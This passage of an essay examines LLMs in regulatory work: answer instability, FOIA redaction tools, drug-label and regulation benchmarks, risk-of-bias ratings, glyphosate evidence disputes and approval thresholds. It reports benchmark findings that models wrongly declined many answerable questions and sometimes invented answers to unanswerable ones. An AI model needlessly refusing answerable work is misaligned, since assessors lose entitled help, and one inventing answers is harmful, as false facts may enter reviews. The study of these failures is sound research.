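One requirement was that a study include at least two meters and at least ten measurements per meter at each glucose level. On a single day, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times. The "Satisfied" and "Not satisfied" answers quoted different studies from the same document, and a reviewer who checked either quotation would have found it genuine.

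Within one day, answers changed on 0 to 18 of the 70 prompts, depending on the service. The cited evidence usually changed more often than the answer. When accessed through its maker's own service, Opus 5.5 changed its answer on 11 prompts but cited different passages on 23. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same answer to each prompt in all five runs on any given day, but its answers to one or two prompts changed between days. An agency that tested it on only one day would have wrongly concluded that its answers were stable.

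Suzuki measured whether the answers were repeatable, not whether they were correct. A perfectly repeatable tool with a 1% cut-off would omit the four liver injuries every time. Peters and Chin-Yee retested several models and found no significant change in the overall tendency to generalise. Disagreement between runs is more useful than agreement because it identifies questions that a reviewer should answer from the documents.

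### Redacting public records

When people request federal records under the US Freedom of Information Act, agencies black out the parts that the law protects. Redacting a home address or a patient's name is mostly clerical work. Trade secrets and confidential commercial information, which regulators must also protect, are harder to recognise. The FDA's regulations define a trade secret as a commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that is used in making a product and results from innovation or substantial effort. Nobody can tell from the page alone whether a drying temperature in a drug's manufacturing record meets that definition, because it may be standard throughout the industry or the company may already have published it in a patent.

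In November 2026, the US health department described tests of an AI system that finds duplicate records, helps decide which records answer a request and proposes redactions. In one test, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the system processed 13,089 pages in eight hours and four minutes and applied 148,813 redactions. In another, it processed 44,811 pages in 19 hours and 16 minutes. The department reported an error rate below 5% and said human analysts review and approve all the system's suggestions.

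The first test averaged about five redactions a second. An analyst who spent five seconds on each would need more than 200 hours, so the eight hours probably cover only the software's work. It is also unclear whether the error rate is the share of documents with a mistake, which would mean up to 55 of the 1,102 documents in the first test, or the share of redactions, which could mean more than 7,000 mistakes.

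FDA officials had earlier claimed 98% accuracy for AI redaction of commercial information, according to Skadden. This figure has a similar problem, because a tool that redacted nothing would treat 98% of the words correctly on a 500-word page with 10 confidential words. To show how well the tool works, the agency would have to report separately how much confidential information it missed and how much public information it hid.

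Those two errors harm different people. Disclosing a trade secret can damage a company permanently, and the company will complain. Redacting too much may hide evidence of an agency's mistake, and the requester can't see what is missing. An agency that wants to avoid trouble will therefore tend to redact too much, and a tool that learns from the agency's past decisions may do the same. FedScoop's *Homeland Security plans to add more AI to FOIA processing* reports that Abigail Kunkler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, made this prediction about a tool planned by the Department of Homeland Security. The department has classed that tool as not high-impact, so the strictest federal safeguards in section 4 will not apply to it.

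Skadden reports that the FDA also uses Elsa to help determine whether a company has publicly acknowledged submitting an application. Staff can look up that fact, so checking it is much closer to administrative work than deciding whether a process is secret. An agency could reasonably automate more of this checking and keep its disclosure specialists for decisions about secrecy.

### Human summaries omit things too

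A defender of these tools can point out that people also select, omit and exaggerate. Humans wrote the misleading abstracts discussed in *Less is More*, and a tired assessor might overlook four liver injuries among 600 reports. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) lists the evidence behind the view that LLMs have largely solved summarisation. LLM summaries contain fewer hallucinations than human ones, readers often prefer them, and LLM judges rate them higher. The paper also identifies weaknesses in this evidence, since LLM judges may favour their own output and researchers may count background that a human writer added on purpose as a hallucination.

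Direct comparisons with experts have produced mixed results. Peters and Chin-Yee compared LLM summaries of 100 medical articles with specialists' summaries of the same articles in NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the LLM summaries as in the specialists' summaries, which did not differ significantly from the original articles. Writers in a university press office might have generalised more often than the specialists did.

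*Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller difference. Ten specialists each answered one clinical question in 200 to 300 words, and three LLMs answered the same questions using abstracts. The specialists then rated summaries on questions other than their own, without knowing who had written them. On a ten-point scale, they gave the human summaries 9.14 for correctness and those by Anthropic's Sonnet 9.12. They also rated the human summaries higher for completeness (8.86 against 8.40) and usefulness (8.14 against 7.34), although neither difference was statistically significant. They liked the human summary best in 26 of 50 comparisons, but they also deducted points from human summaries for missing concepts and references.

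A good LLM may therefore summarise a narrow topic about as well as a specialist, and it would be unfair to reject one for making mistakes that people also make. But using an LLM doesn't make summarising an administrative task. Agencies have long treated a human reviewer's summary of the clinical data as part of the scientific review, and they give the job to someone with medical training because it requires deciding what matters. A reviewer who writes the summary also has to read the reports, and may remember the liver injuries when she works on the label. If an LLM writes the summary, it's possible that nobody at the agency has read the reports.

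## How well do AI systems do on evaluative regulatory tasks?

An agency that uses an LLM to summarise evidence may next ask it what the evidence shows. Researchers have tested LLMs on such questions, from finding a dose on a drug label to judging whether a clinical trial was sound. Every test needs a reference standard, the set of answers treated as correct. Testers can copy a dose from the label, but to decide whether a trial was sound they have to rely on experts, who often disagree. Scores are therefore harder to interpret when the task is closer to the judgements regulators make.

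### Answering questions from drug labels

When FDA staff assess a generic medicine, they compare it with the approved original, and the original's label is one of their main sources. *FDARxBench* (Xiong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tested ten LLMs on questions about such labels. FDA generic drug assessors helped design the benchmark (a standard set of test questions).

The team split 700 prescription labels, mostly for drugs that patients swallow, into numbered passages. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, wrote questions and answers from selected passages. Three FDA assessors then rated 50 of the questions for relevance to their work, and pairs of assessors agreed 88% of the time on average. For example, it is useful to ask whether food changes the absorption of the painkiller Zorvolex, but less useful to ask whether the drug causes cancer in mice, because the answer is unlikely to affect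 how anyone uses the label. An LLM rated the remaining questions using the same instructions as the assessors. On the 50 questions the assessors had rated, it matched their majority view 76% of the time. After further filtering, 17,223 questions remained.

Of these questions, 9,888 need one section of the label and 3,400 need two. The other 3,935 have no answer in the label, and the correct response is to decline. The team wrote them by inserting a medical term that appears nowhere in the document. One asks how to monitor BNP, a blood marker of heart failure, in patients taking a drug named New Day. The models also had to cite the passages they used. Assessors need citations to trace each answer to the label, and they need models to decline when the label has no answer because an invented one could enter a review as a fact about the original drug.

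The table shows the share of answerable questions that the models got right.

| What the model received | One section: average (best) | Two sections: average (best) |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 22% (37%) | 34% (52%) |
| The whole label | 53% (56%) | 40% (47%) |
| Only the passages behind the answer | 79% (82%) | 74% (82%) |

The models did much better when given the right passages than when given the whole label, so their main difficulty was finding the evidence. Scores also fell as labels got longer. The average label has about 7,700 tokens (words or parts of words), far shorter than a dossier of many thousands of pages. Search software did not solve the problem. The best method Xiong and colleagues tried put the right passage among its top ten results for only 81% of one-section questions.

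Most models were too cautious. They declined 97% of the unanswerable questions on average, but also 17% of the one-section questions and 28% of the two-section questions, which the label does answer. This probably explains why GPT-5.1 answered 52% of the two-section questions correctly without the label but only 46% with it. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly declined the fewest questions but answered 23% of the unanswerable ones. For a regulator, needless refusals are usually less harmful than invented answers, because a refusal takes some of an assessor's time, while an invented answer may go unnoticed.

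Citations were also weak. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missing passages, the best models scored 0.53 for one-section questions and 0.46 for two-section questions. Some citations marked wrong may have been valid, because labels repeat facts and the benchmark accepts only the passage the question came from.

The accuracy scores are probably too low as well. An LLM marked the answers, and on a sample of 19 one-section answers it rejected a third of those that human markers accepted. Some of the two-section questions are also strange. One asks how the peak blood level of dextroamphetamine after a 10 mg dose compares with the strength of the solution in the bottle, which no assessor would need to know. GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the questions, scored highest on the two-section questions when it had the right passages, ahead of GPT-5.2. This suggests the marking partly rewards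 answers that resemble GPT-4o-mini's own. Newer models may also do better.

Most of this is administrative work by the tests in section 1, because anyone can check the answer against the label. The errors therefore matter less than they would in an evaluative task, as long as someone checks.

### Comparing the rules of two countries

A company that wants to sell a drug in both the United States and China has to know where their rules differ. *Sino-US-DrugQA* (Fu, Chen and Lu, 2026) contains 11,444 multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese, based on 134 Chinese regulations and 195 documents setting out US federal rules. One DeepSeek model drafted the questions and another screened them. Two experts from Shanghai's market-regulation system then reviewed 1,432 of the questions, including all those the screening had marked as faulty.

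In July 2026, the researchers gave four models each question with four possible answers, but without the text of the rules.

| Model | Rules of one country | Comparing the two countries | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88.9% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89.4% | 80.4% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 86.9% | 82.5% | 85.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Max | 85.8% | 79.2% | 83.2% |

These scores are much higher than those on FDARxBench, but the two sets are not comparable, because guessing alone would give 25% here and recognising a correct answer is easier than writing one.

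All four models did worse on comparisons, by 4 to 9 percentage points. Faulty questions may explain some of this gap. The two experts agreed 93% of the time on whether the marked answer to a question was correct, but only 72.5% of the time on whether a comparison was sound. They also found serious errors in 18 of 500 questions that had passed the automatic screening.

One example comparison from Fu and colleagues contrasts China's limit of 60 working days for reviewing a clinical trial application with the lack of any fixed timeline in the United States. But US rules generally let a company start a trial 30 days after the FDA receives its application, unless the agency puts the trial on hold. Software had paired Chinese and American passages by the similarity of their concepts, so the comparison may be right about the American passage the software found and still mislead a company planning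 a trial.

### Deciding which requirements a machine can check

Section 1 separated administrative from evaluative uses partly by whether a person can check the output against a fixed rule. An agency with thousands of requirements might want an LLM to sort them in the same way. A program can confirm that a firm keeps its logs for 24 months, but not that a disclosure is "adequate". Many rules contain conditions of both kinds. If a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days, counting the days is arithmetic, but deciding which conflicts are material takes judgement. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, October 2026) tested whether LLMs can tell the two kinds apart. Four models classified 832 conditions by whether a fixed procedure can settle them or they require judgement. Just over a third of the conditions came from real rules and guidance, and the rest came from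 invented examples and existing LLM benchmarks.

Rhodes measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. On clear cases, kappa between pairs of models was 0.92 to 0.99. On 231 conditions from the EU's AI Act and guidance from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, it fell to 0.20 to 0.50. GPT-4o classed 41 of these conditions as checkable, while Llama 3.1 classed 145.

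An agency could not solve this by choosing the most cautious model, because which model is more cautious can depend on the text. On 73 rules for an AI agent that handles credit, GPT-4o became more permissive than Llama, classing 62 rules as checkable while Llama classed 48. When all four models agreed that a condition in the regulatory text was checkable, they were right 97% of the time, but requiring agreement found only 21% of the checkable conditions. On the credit agent's rules, they were right 83% of the time when they all agreed that a rule was checkable.

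Rhodes suggests that the models misjudged the credit rules because the rules refer to data fields, such as one recording that a customer consented. Checking the field looks mechanical, but the AI agent itself fills it in. Similarly, in drug reviews, a program can easily count the adverse events that a trial database marks as unrelated to treatment, but each mark is a trial doctor's opinion.

The evidence has several weaknesses. An LLM assigned the reference labels for the AI Act and FINRA conditions, none of the real rules concern medicines, and the models are old (GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024). When a person labelled 53 FINRA rules instead, the models disagreed with one another about as much as before, but they all erred mainly towards calling rules a matter of judgement. The evidence that models disagree about which rules require judgement is therefore stronger than the evidence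 for the direction of their errors.

### Rating a trial's risk of bias

A trial has a risk of bias if flaws in its design, conduct or reporting could distort the result, for instance because patients knew which drug they were taking. Reviewers have to consider this risk when deciding how much weight to give a study. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, has a standard tool for assessing it called RoB 2. An assessor answers 22 questions about a trial and uses the answers to rate five areas as "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk". The overall rating is usually that of the worst area.

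*Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) tested whether ten LLMs follow the tool's rules, using 626 assessments of 201 trials. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, correctly recognised whether a follow-up question applied 98.9% of the time, but only 45.1% of its assessments were consistent from beginning to end. Several open models scored close to zero.

Mismatches across the five areas compound, which explains the large drop. Gemini's rating of an area matched the rating implied by its own answers in 95%, 58%, 88%, 97% and 99% of cases. If errors in different areas are independent, all five ratings should match in about 47% of cases, the product of these figures. Most of the loss comes from the area at 58%, which concerns whether patients or doctors departed from the planned treatment.

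An agency could avoid this kind of error by having the LLM answer the 22 questions and an ordinary program calculate the ratings, but the program would not correct wrong answers. A model that misreads a trial but follows every rule would still score perfectly on consistency, so these scores do not measure how often Gemini would agree with an expert.

Two other studies did compare LLMs with people, though with models from early 2025 that are now mainly of historical interest. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o3 with a panel of three people, who rated the same 50 trials from published reviews without knowing the published ratings. *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) compared o3, DeepSeek v3, Grok 3 and Gemini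 Flash 2.0 with published ratings of 200 trials, half made with RoB 2 and half with its simpler predecessor.

The table gives kappa for the overall ratings. The two studies' figures are not comparable, because Gandhi and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses.

| Study and tool | LLM and people | People and people |
|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues, RoB 2 | 0.23 with the panel; 0.14 with the published ratings | 0.36 between the panel and the published ratings; 0.56 within the panel |
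| Nyrhi and colleagues, RoB 2 | 0.06 to 0.13 | Typically 0.15 to 0.20, from earlier research |
| Nyrhi and colleagues, older tool | 0.27 to 0.39 | Typically higher than for the LLMs |

The LLMs agreed with people less than people agreed with one another, but agreement among people was also low. Gandhi and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Minozzi's team in which experienced reviewers using RoB 2 had a kappa of only 0.16.

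The published reviewers were the most lenient, rating 12% of the trials as high risk, compared with 22% for the panel and 34% for o3. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that published reviewers may have an incentive to be lenient, since low-risk trials make their conclusions look stronger. The researchers think o3 was harsh partly because they had instructed it to rely only on what an article reported, while the panel looked up missing details in trial registries. Of the 11 trials that the panel rated as high risk, o3 and the published reviewers each identified 5. But o3 also flagged 12 trials that the panel had not rated as high risk, while the published reviewers flagged 1.

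### What a score means when experts disagree

Suppose a yes-or-no question about a trial has a right answer, and each expert independently gets it right 80% of the time. Two experts will then agree on 68% of trials, because both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%. A model that was always right would agree with either expert on only 80% of trials, while a less accurate model that had learned to copy one expert's mistakes could agree with that expert on 95%. So a model that agrees with an expert on 68% of trials may be as accurate as an expert, but one that agrees on more than 80% may be imitating the expert whose answers were used to score it.

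When a question has no right answer, a model's score measures only how closely its standards match those of the reference reviewers, so the choice of reviewers can make a large difference. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025) had three experienced reviewers rate 46 trials and agree on their answers. Their ratings still differed significantly from Cochrane's published ratings of the same trials. *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on a checklist for whether observational studies report their methods properly. Junior reviewers tended to accept what a study's authors claimed, while senior reviewers and the LLMs were stricter. The same LLM answers could therefore seem too harsh when judged by junior reviewers but reasonable when judged by senior ones.

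Agreement is also a poor guide to which errors a model makes. In the RoB 2 test by Nyrhi and colleagues, Gemini Flash 2.0 had the highest kappa, at 0.13, and o3 the lowest, at 0.06. But Gemini identified only 5% of the trials that the published reviewers had rated as having a high risk of bias, while o3 identified 55%. A regulator looking for such trials would have been better served by o3, if its staff had time to check more false alarms.

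### Causes and approvals

None of these tests required a model to judge whether a drug caused a patient's illness. Such judgments would be harder to mark because the FDA's seven factors for judging causation (section 1) have no fixed weights. Suppose a patient who drinks heavily has liver failure three weeks after starting a drug, and never takes the drug again. One assessor might call the drug the probable cause because the timing fits, while another might call it only a possible cause because alcohol could explain the failure.

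Testers could use a panel's majority view as the reference, but the scores would then be as ambiguous as those for risk of bias. They could instead use only patients who took the drug again and fell ill again, since those cases have much firmer answers. However, doctors have good reason not to restart a drug that may have injured someone. The cases where they do are also the easiest, so a model could score well on them and still be unreliable on the rest.

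Approval decisions seem easier to mark because agencies announce them. A researcher could give a model the evidence from past applications and count how often it reached the agency's conclusion. But the model may have read about those decisions during training. Gandhi and colleagues had the same concern about published ratings, but o3 agreed with them so rarely that it probably had not memorised them. A high score may also just reflect a high approval rate. If an agency approved 85 of 100 applications, a program that always answered "approve" would score 85% and miss every refusal.

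Such a test would also treat the agency's decisions as always right. If an agency approved a drug and withdrew it two years later because of liver damage, a model that had recommended refusal would be marked wrong, even though its advice turned out to be good. Comparing the model's reasons with the agency's written reviews would be more informative, but people would then have to judge which reasons were better.

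The South African test of LEXI (section 3) used actual dossiers, so it comes closer to a regulator's work than any of these benchmarks does. However, LEXI did not recommend whether to approve a medicine.

### Which failures better models can fix

Some failures should become rarer as models improve. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), LLMs appraised research papers on microbes and cancer. The smaller models, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, sometimes misunderstood technical terms about methods, which led GPT-5 Nano to rate some evidence as weaker than it was. The larger GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro understood the terms well enough, and the GPT-5 models came closest to the experts' appraisals. Failures to find the right passage in a long label are similar, because the answer is in the label and a better model or search tool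 can find it.

Other failures are only partly technical. All four models that Nyrhi and colleagues tested failed to retrieve public trial protocols, even after correctly identifying the registration numbers. An agency could easily supply the protocols. Yet when the researchers replaced the ratings that depended on a missing protocol with the human reviewers' ratings, o3's overall agreement on RoB 2 did not improve, and DeepSeek's rose only from 0.12 to 0.19. The models seem to have applied a stricter standard than the reviewers.

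Even a very capable model cannot score well on a question when experts have no common standard for answering it, because there is almost no shared opinion for the model to match. The clearest example is whether departures from the planned treatment biased a trial. In Minozzi's study, kappa between experienced reviewers on this question was 0.04, barely better than chance. Kappa between o3 and the panel was 0.03, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also contradicted its own answers most often in this area.

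An agency can increase agreement by writing better instructions. Minozzi's team later found that instructions on how to apply RoB 2 made human reviewers more consistent. When Rhodes gave the four models longer instructions, with a decision procedure and eight worked examples, the share of AI Act conditions they disagreed on fell from 65% to 34%. But consistent answers can still be wrong. Across the AI Act and FINRA texts, the models now agreed on 71 conditions they had previously disagreed on, but their shared answer matched the reference for only 58% of these. Labeling all 71 checkable would have matched the reference for 75%.

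Rhodes then replaced the eight examples with eight equally correct ones. The models settled a somewhat different set of conditions, and their shared answers matched the reference 76% of the time. If this also happens with instructions for reviewing drugs, whoever chooses the examples will influence the results without having looked at any applications.

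## Can a machine weigh ambiguous evidence?

At the food and drug law conference in May 2026, the FDA's Steven Musser gave an example of how AI can mislead a toxicologist. As Skadden paraphrases him, a tool may report that 100 published papers conclude that a substance is dangerous and three conclude that it isn't, without assessing how well the researchers designed and ran any of the studies. Most readers would conclude that the substance is dangerous, even though the three studies might be the only sound ones.

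A lopsided count can arise even if every laboratory works honestly. Suppose that scientists test a harmless substance 2,000 times and that each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. About 100 tests will suggest danger. If journals publish all of those and only three of the 1,900 reassuring results, the tool's accurate count of published studies will make the substance look dangerous. In a real case with the same count, the three reassuring studies could instead be the mistaken ones, perhaps because they were too small to detect the harm.

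Musser was describing a tool that only counts. Current LLMs can also appraise each study if asked, although their ratings of trials agree poorly with experts' ratings (section 6). Musser also told the same panel that AI is good at "drawing conclusions that we as humans cannot see", according to *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI* (Eglovitch, 2026). Weighing studies is harder than appraising them, because experts who have read them closely and know that they differ in quality can still weigh them differently.

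### Two verdicts on glyphosate

Glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup, is the world's most widely used herbicide. In March 2015, 17 experts convened by the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". In November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses pesticides for the EU, concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people. EFSA's *Glyphosate* reports that all but one of the member states' experts agreed that neither the human nor the animal studies showed a causal link.

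IARC and EFSA admitted different studies. IARC (2015) explains that it uses only public evidence detailed enough for outsiders to check. Companies had run most of the long animal studies of glyphosate to satisfy regulators, so IARC knew them only from summaries that other agencies had published. EFSA had the full reports. *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity* (Tarazona, Court-Marques et al., 2017), written by people who had worked on the European assessment, says that EFSA also had five valid studies in mice and rats that IARC lacked.

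EFSA therefore had more evidence, but outsiders could not check all of it. In 2016 Portier, Armstrong and colleagues objected in *Differences in the carcinogenic evaluation of glyphosate* that independent scientists could not review part of the European conclusion because it relied on confidential data. There are good reasons both for using only published evidence and for including confidential data. An AI tool's access to documents would settle that choice without anyone debating it. An LLM that searches only published papers would have roughly the evidence IARC had, and one connected to a regulator's files would have something closer to EFSA's.

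The two bodies also asked different questions. IARC asks whether a substance can cause cancer (a hazard) and leaves others to estimate how likely cancer is at the doses people receive (a risk). It considered glyphosate together with the commercial products that contain it, while EFSA assessed glyphosate alone, because national authorities assess each product separately. Some of the other ingredients in these products are far more toxic to cells than glyphosate. According to the European assessment, quoted in Food Safety News' *EFSA finds glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer in humans* (2015), the distinction between glyphosate and the products containing it "mainly explains" the disagreement.

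This explanation is probably incomplete. EFSA, like IARC, reached a conclusion about hazard, and IARC says the animal evidence it called "sufficient" came from studies of pure glyphosate. Chartres, Sass and colleagues (2022), in *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent*, report that a workshop on such disputes attributed the disagreement mainly to different readings of the animal studies. Portier also co-wrote that paper, so it is not independent, but a 1983 mouse study shows how much interpretation can matter. The table gives the kidney tumours in male mice, using counts published by Tarazona and colleagues.

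| Daily dose (mg per kg of body weight) | Mice with kidney tumours |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 49 |
| 157 | 0 of 49 |
| 814 | 1 of 50 |
| 4,841 | 3 of 50 |

One way to analyse these numbers is to compare the highest dose with no dose. If glyphosate had no effect, chance alone would produce an excess at least this large about 32% of the time. Another is to test whether tumours become more common as the dose rises across all four groups. Chance alone would produce a trend this strong only about 3% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, the same 198 mice give a negative result on the first test and a positive result on the second.

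IARC relied on the trend, while EFSA counted the lack of a significant difference between individual groups against it. Portier and colleagues reply that trend tests are better at detecting rare tumours, and Chartres and colleagues point out that under the US EPA's cancer guidelines, a significant result on either test is enough to reject chance. Requiring both would miss more real carcinogens. Accepting either one would produce more false alarms, which are already likely because toxicologists look for many kinds of tumour in both sexes and several studies. With ten independent tests of a harmless substance, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 40%.

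The assessors also disagreed about the highest dose, which was nearly five times the recommended maximum for such studies. Tarazona and colleagues argue that a dose that large can damage tissue and so cause tumours that lower doses would not. They cite weight loss and changes in the liver and bladder. Portier and colleagues answer that slight weight loss does not show excessive toxicity, and that the European report described no serious toxic effects in the mice.

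The European experts and Chartres and colleagues also disagree about how closely the studies should match. In a 1993 study, 4 of 50 male mice on the highest dose (1,000 mg per kg) developed haemangiosarcoma, a cancer of the blood vessels, and none in the other groups did. In the 1983 study, none of 49 mice developed it at almost five times that dose. The European experts took this inconsistency as a sign that the 1993 result was due to chance. Chartres and colleagues think it was unreasonable to expect raw counts to match when laboratories had used different diets, durations and strains of mice. They cite a later pooled analysis that adjusted for such differences and found consistent results for many tumours.

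Both bodies used the same human studies but disagreed about what they showed. Several case-control studies, which compare the past exposures of people with and without a disease, had linked glyphosate to non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer. The Agricultural Health Study, which followed more than 50,000 American farmers and pesticide applicators, had found no link. EFSA's experts gave more weight to the study that followed people over time. Portier and colleagues gave it less, because the median follow-up was only 6.7 years and the analysis included 92 lymphoma cases, compared with 650 in a pooled analysis of American case-control studies. The Agricultural Health Study estimated a 10% increase in risk, with a plausible range from a 30% decrease to a 90% increase, so it could not rule out either view.

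A good LLM could probably list all these arguments, and a reviewer might find the list useful. But the list would not show how much weight each argument deserves, and no study can measure that directly. An LLM's training text might also lead it to overestimate how much experts agree. Chartres and colleagues observe that a committee's working procedures can hide real differences between members when it publishes under a collective signature.

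More data have not settled whether glyphosate causes cancer. According to G4Food's *Glifosatul, din nou în centrul controversei*, researchers led by Italy's Ramazzini Institute reported more tumours in June 2025 in an experiment on 1,020 rats, some of which received glyphosate at the EU's acceptable daily intake. The European Chemicals Agency reviewed the study and kept its position that glyphosate does not warrant a cancer classification, according to Henderson's *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data*. EFSA has not yet given its view on the risk.

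The US National Institutes of Health released three documents on glyphosate in November 2026. *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026), a press release from the campaign group Center for Biological Diversity, presents them as evidence of a link. In *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer* (2026), the blogger Health Nerd finds no new data in them and little support for a link to cancer. The EPA expects to publish its own updated assessment by the end of the year, according to National Law Review's *EPA and HHS Announce New Scientific Partnership to Strengthen Glyphosate Review* (2026). David Eastmond, a toxicologist who served on a UN expert committee on glyphosate in 2016, calls the overall picture "messy" in *Politicians Say Glyphosate Weedkiller Causes Cancer But Evidence Not Clear-Cut* (2026).

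Disagreements like the well-known one over glyphosate are not unusual. Tarazona and colleagues found that the EU and IARC had given equivalent classifications to 29 of 53 pesticides. For the other 24, the EU was stricter slightly more often than IARC. Some of these differences arose only because one body had newer evidence. Chartres and colleagues describe four official assessments of PFOA, a persistent industrial chemical, between 2016 and 2018. The assessors set guidance levels of 89, 30, 9 and 2 nanograms per millilitre of blood serum. The levels differed largely because some assessors started from animal studies and others from studies of people.

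### Inductive risk

Competent scientists may choose different rules for interpreting the same mouse data partly because they fear different mistakes. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner wanted much more confidence, for example, that a drug did not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles was free of defects.

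The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject a hypothesis, but can report how probable it is and let others decide what to do. This division of labour would be convenient for an agency with an AI tool. The tool could report a 60% probability that a drug works, and officials could make the value judgements involved in deciding whether to approve it.

Rudner had anticipated the objection. He replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 60% has also accepted a claim, namely that the probability is 60%. A defender of Jeffrey might answer that someone can be more confident of rain than of snow without having accepted any theory about their own confidence. The argument between them seems roughly even on this point.

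Heather Douglas made a stronger reply in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), arguing that scientists have to make uncertain choices long before they have a probability to report. One of her examples is a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists who later re-examined the liver slides disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Counting the borderline slides as cancer makes regulators less likely to miss a dangerous chemical but more likely to regulate needlessly. That choice affects any probability later calculated from the tumour counts, even if the person calculating it doesn't know the choice was made.

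The same is true of the kidney tumours. An assessor who accepts a trend as sufficient will report a higher probability that glyphosate causes cancer than one who also requires a significant difference between groups. Reporting both probabilities would help, and AI could make this easy by rerunning an analysis under dozens of rules. However, someone has to decide which rules are reasonable to include, and officials who receive a range such as 20% to 70% still have to decide what to do.

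Inductive risk can be a reason to demand less evidence before restricting a chemical, but, as with the dose models in section 1, it is not evidence that the chemical causes cancer. *The philosophy of pharmaceutical regulation* goes too far when it describes accepting uncertainty about a drug as "purely based on subjective preferences". The size of the uncertainty is a scientific question, and preferences matter when someone decides how much of it to tolerate.

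### How sure must a regulator be?

The effect of those preferences can be written as a formula. Let *p* be the probability that a drug's benefits exceed its harms. Let *A* be the cost of wrongly approving a drug that fails this test, and *R* the cost of wrongly refusing one that passes it. If the agency approves, it makes a mistake only when the drug fails, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *A*. If it refuses, its expected loss is *p* × *R*. Approval has the lower expected loss when

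(1 − *p*) × *A* < *p* × *R*

Adding *p* × *A* to both sides gives *A* < *p* × (*A* + *R*), and so the agency should approve when

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*)

Suppose the evidence gives a probability of 0.6 that approval is correct. If wrongful approval is three times as harmful as wrongful refusal, the threshold for approval is 3/4, and the agency should refuse. Counting a wrongful refusal as a loss of 1, its expected loss would be 1.2 if it approved and 0.6 if it refused. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 1/2 and it should approve. Two officials could therefore agree about every study and still make opposite decisions, without either making a scientific error.

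| Cost of wrongful approval : wrongful refusal | Probability needed to approve | Decision at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 3 | 0.25 | Approve |
| 1 : 1 | 0.50 | Approve |
| 3 : 1 | 0.75 | Refuse |
| 9 : 1 | 0.90 | Refuse |

The officials don't need to agree on exactly how harmful each error is. At a probability of 0.6, the decision changes when wrongful approval becomes 1.5 times as harmful as wrongful refusal, so they only have to agree on whether the ratio is above or below 1.5. The formula also shows what a recommendation assumes about these harms. If an LLM puts the probability at 0.6 and recommends approval, the recommendation implies that wrongful approval is less than 1.5 times as harmful, even if nobody at the agency chose that figure.

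An agency can also wait for another trial before approving or refusing a drug. Suppose that either mistake counts as a loss of 1 and that another trial would settle whether the drug works. If it does work, the delay harms patients, which counts as a loss of 0.3. With a 0.6 probability that the drug works, the expected loss from waiting is 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.18, compared with 0.4 from approving now and 0.6 from refusing. Real trials are rarely so conclusive, and dying patients may consider the harm from delay much greater.

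The formula also treats "benefits exceed harms" as a factual claim that is either true or false. But people may know a drug's effects well and still disagree about whether they are worth having. The next section discusses such disagreements.

### Aducanumab: one trial for, one against

The FDA had to weigh ambiguous evidence when it reviewed aducanumab, Biogen's drug for early Alzheimer's disease. The drug removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Biogen tested it in two trials with the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, each with about 1,640 patients. The company stopped both in March 2019, after an interim analysis predicted that they would fail.

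Biogen then analysed a larger set of data from the two trials. In EMERGE, patients on the high dose declined 22% less than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning, but in ENGAGE high-dose patients declined 2% more than those on placebo. Biogen argued that too few ENGAGE patients had received the full dose for long enough, partly because many had enrolled before the dosing rules changed.

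A tool that counted trials would report a tie, and one that averaged the two results would report about 10% less decline. A tool that accepted Biogen's explanation would put most weight on EMERGE. The explanation was plausible, but Biogen had developed it after seeing the results, when it is easy to find a reason to give the disappointing trial less weight.

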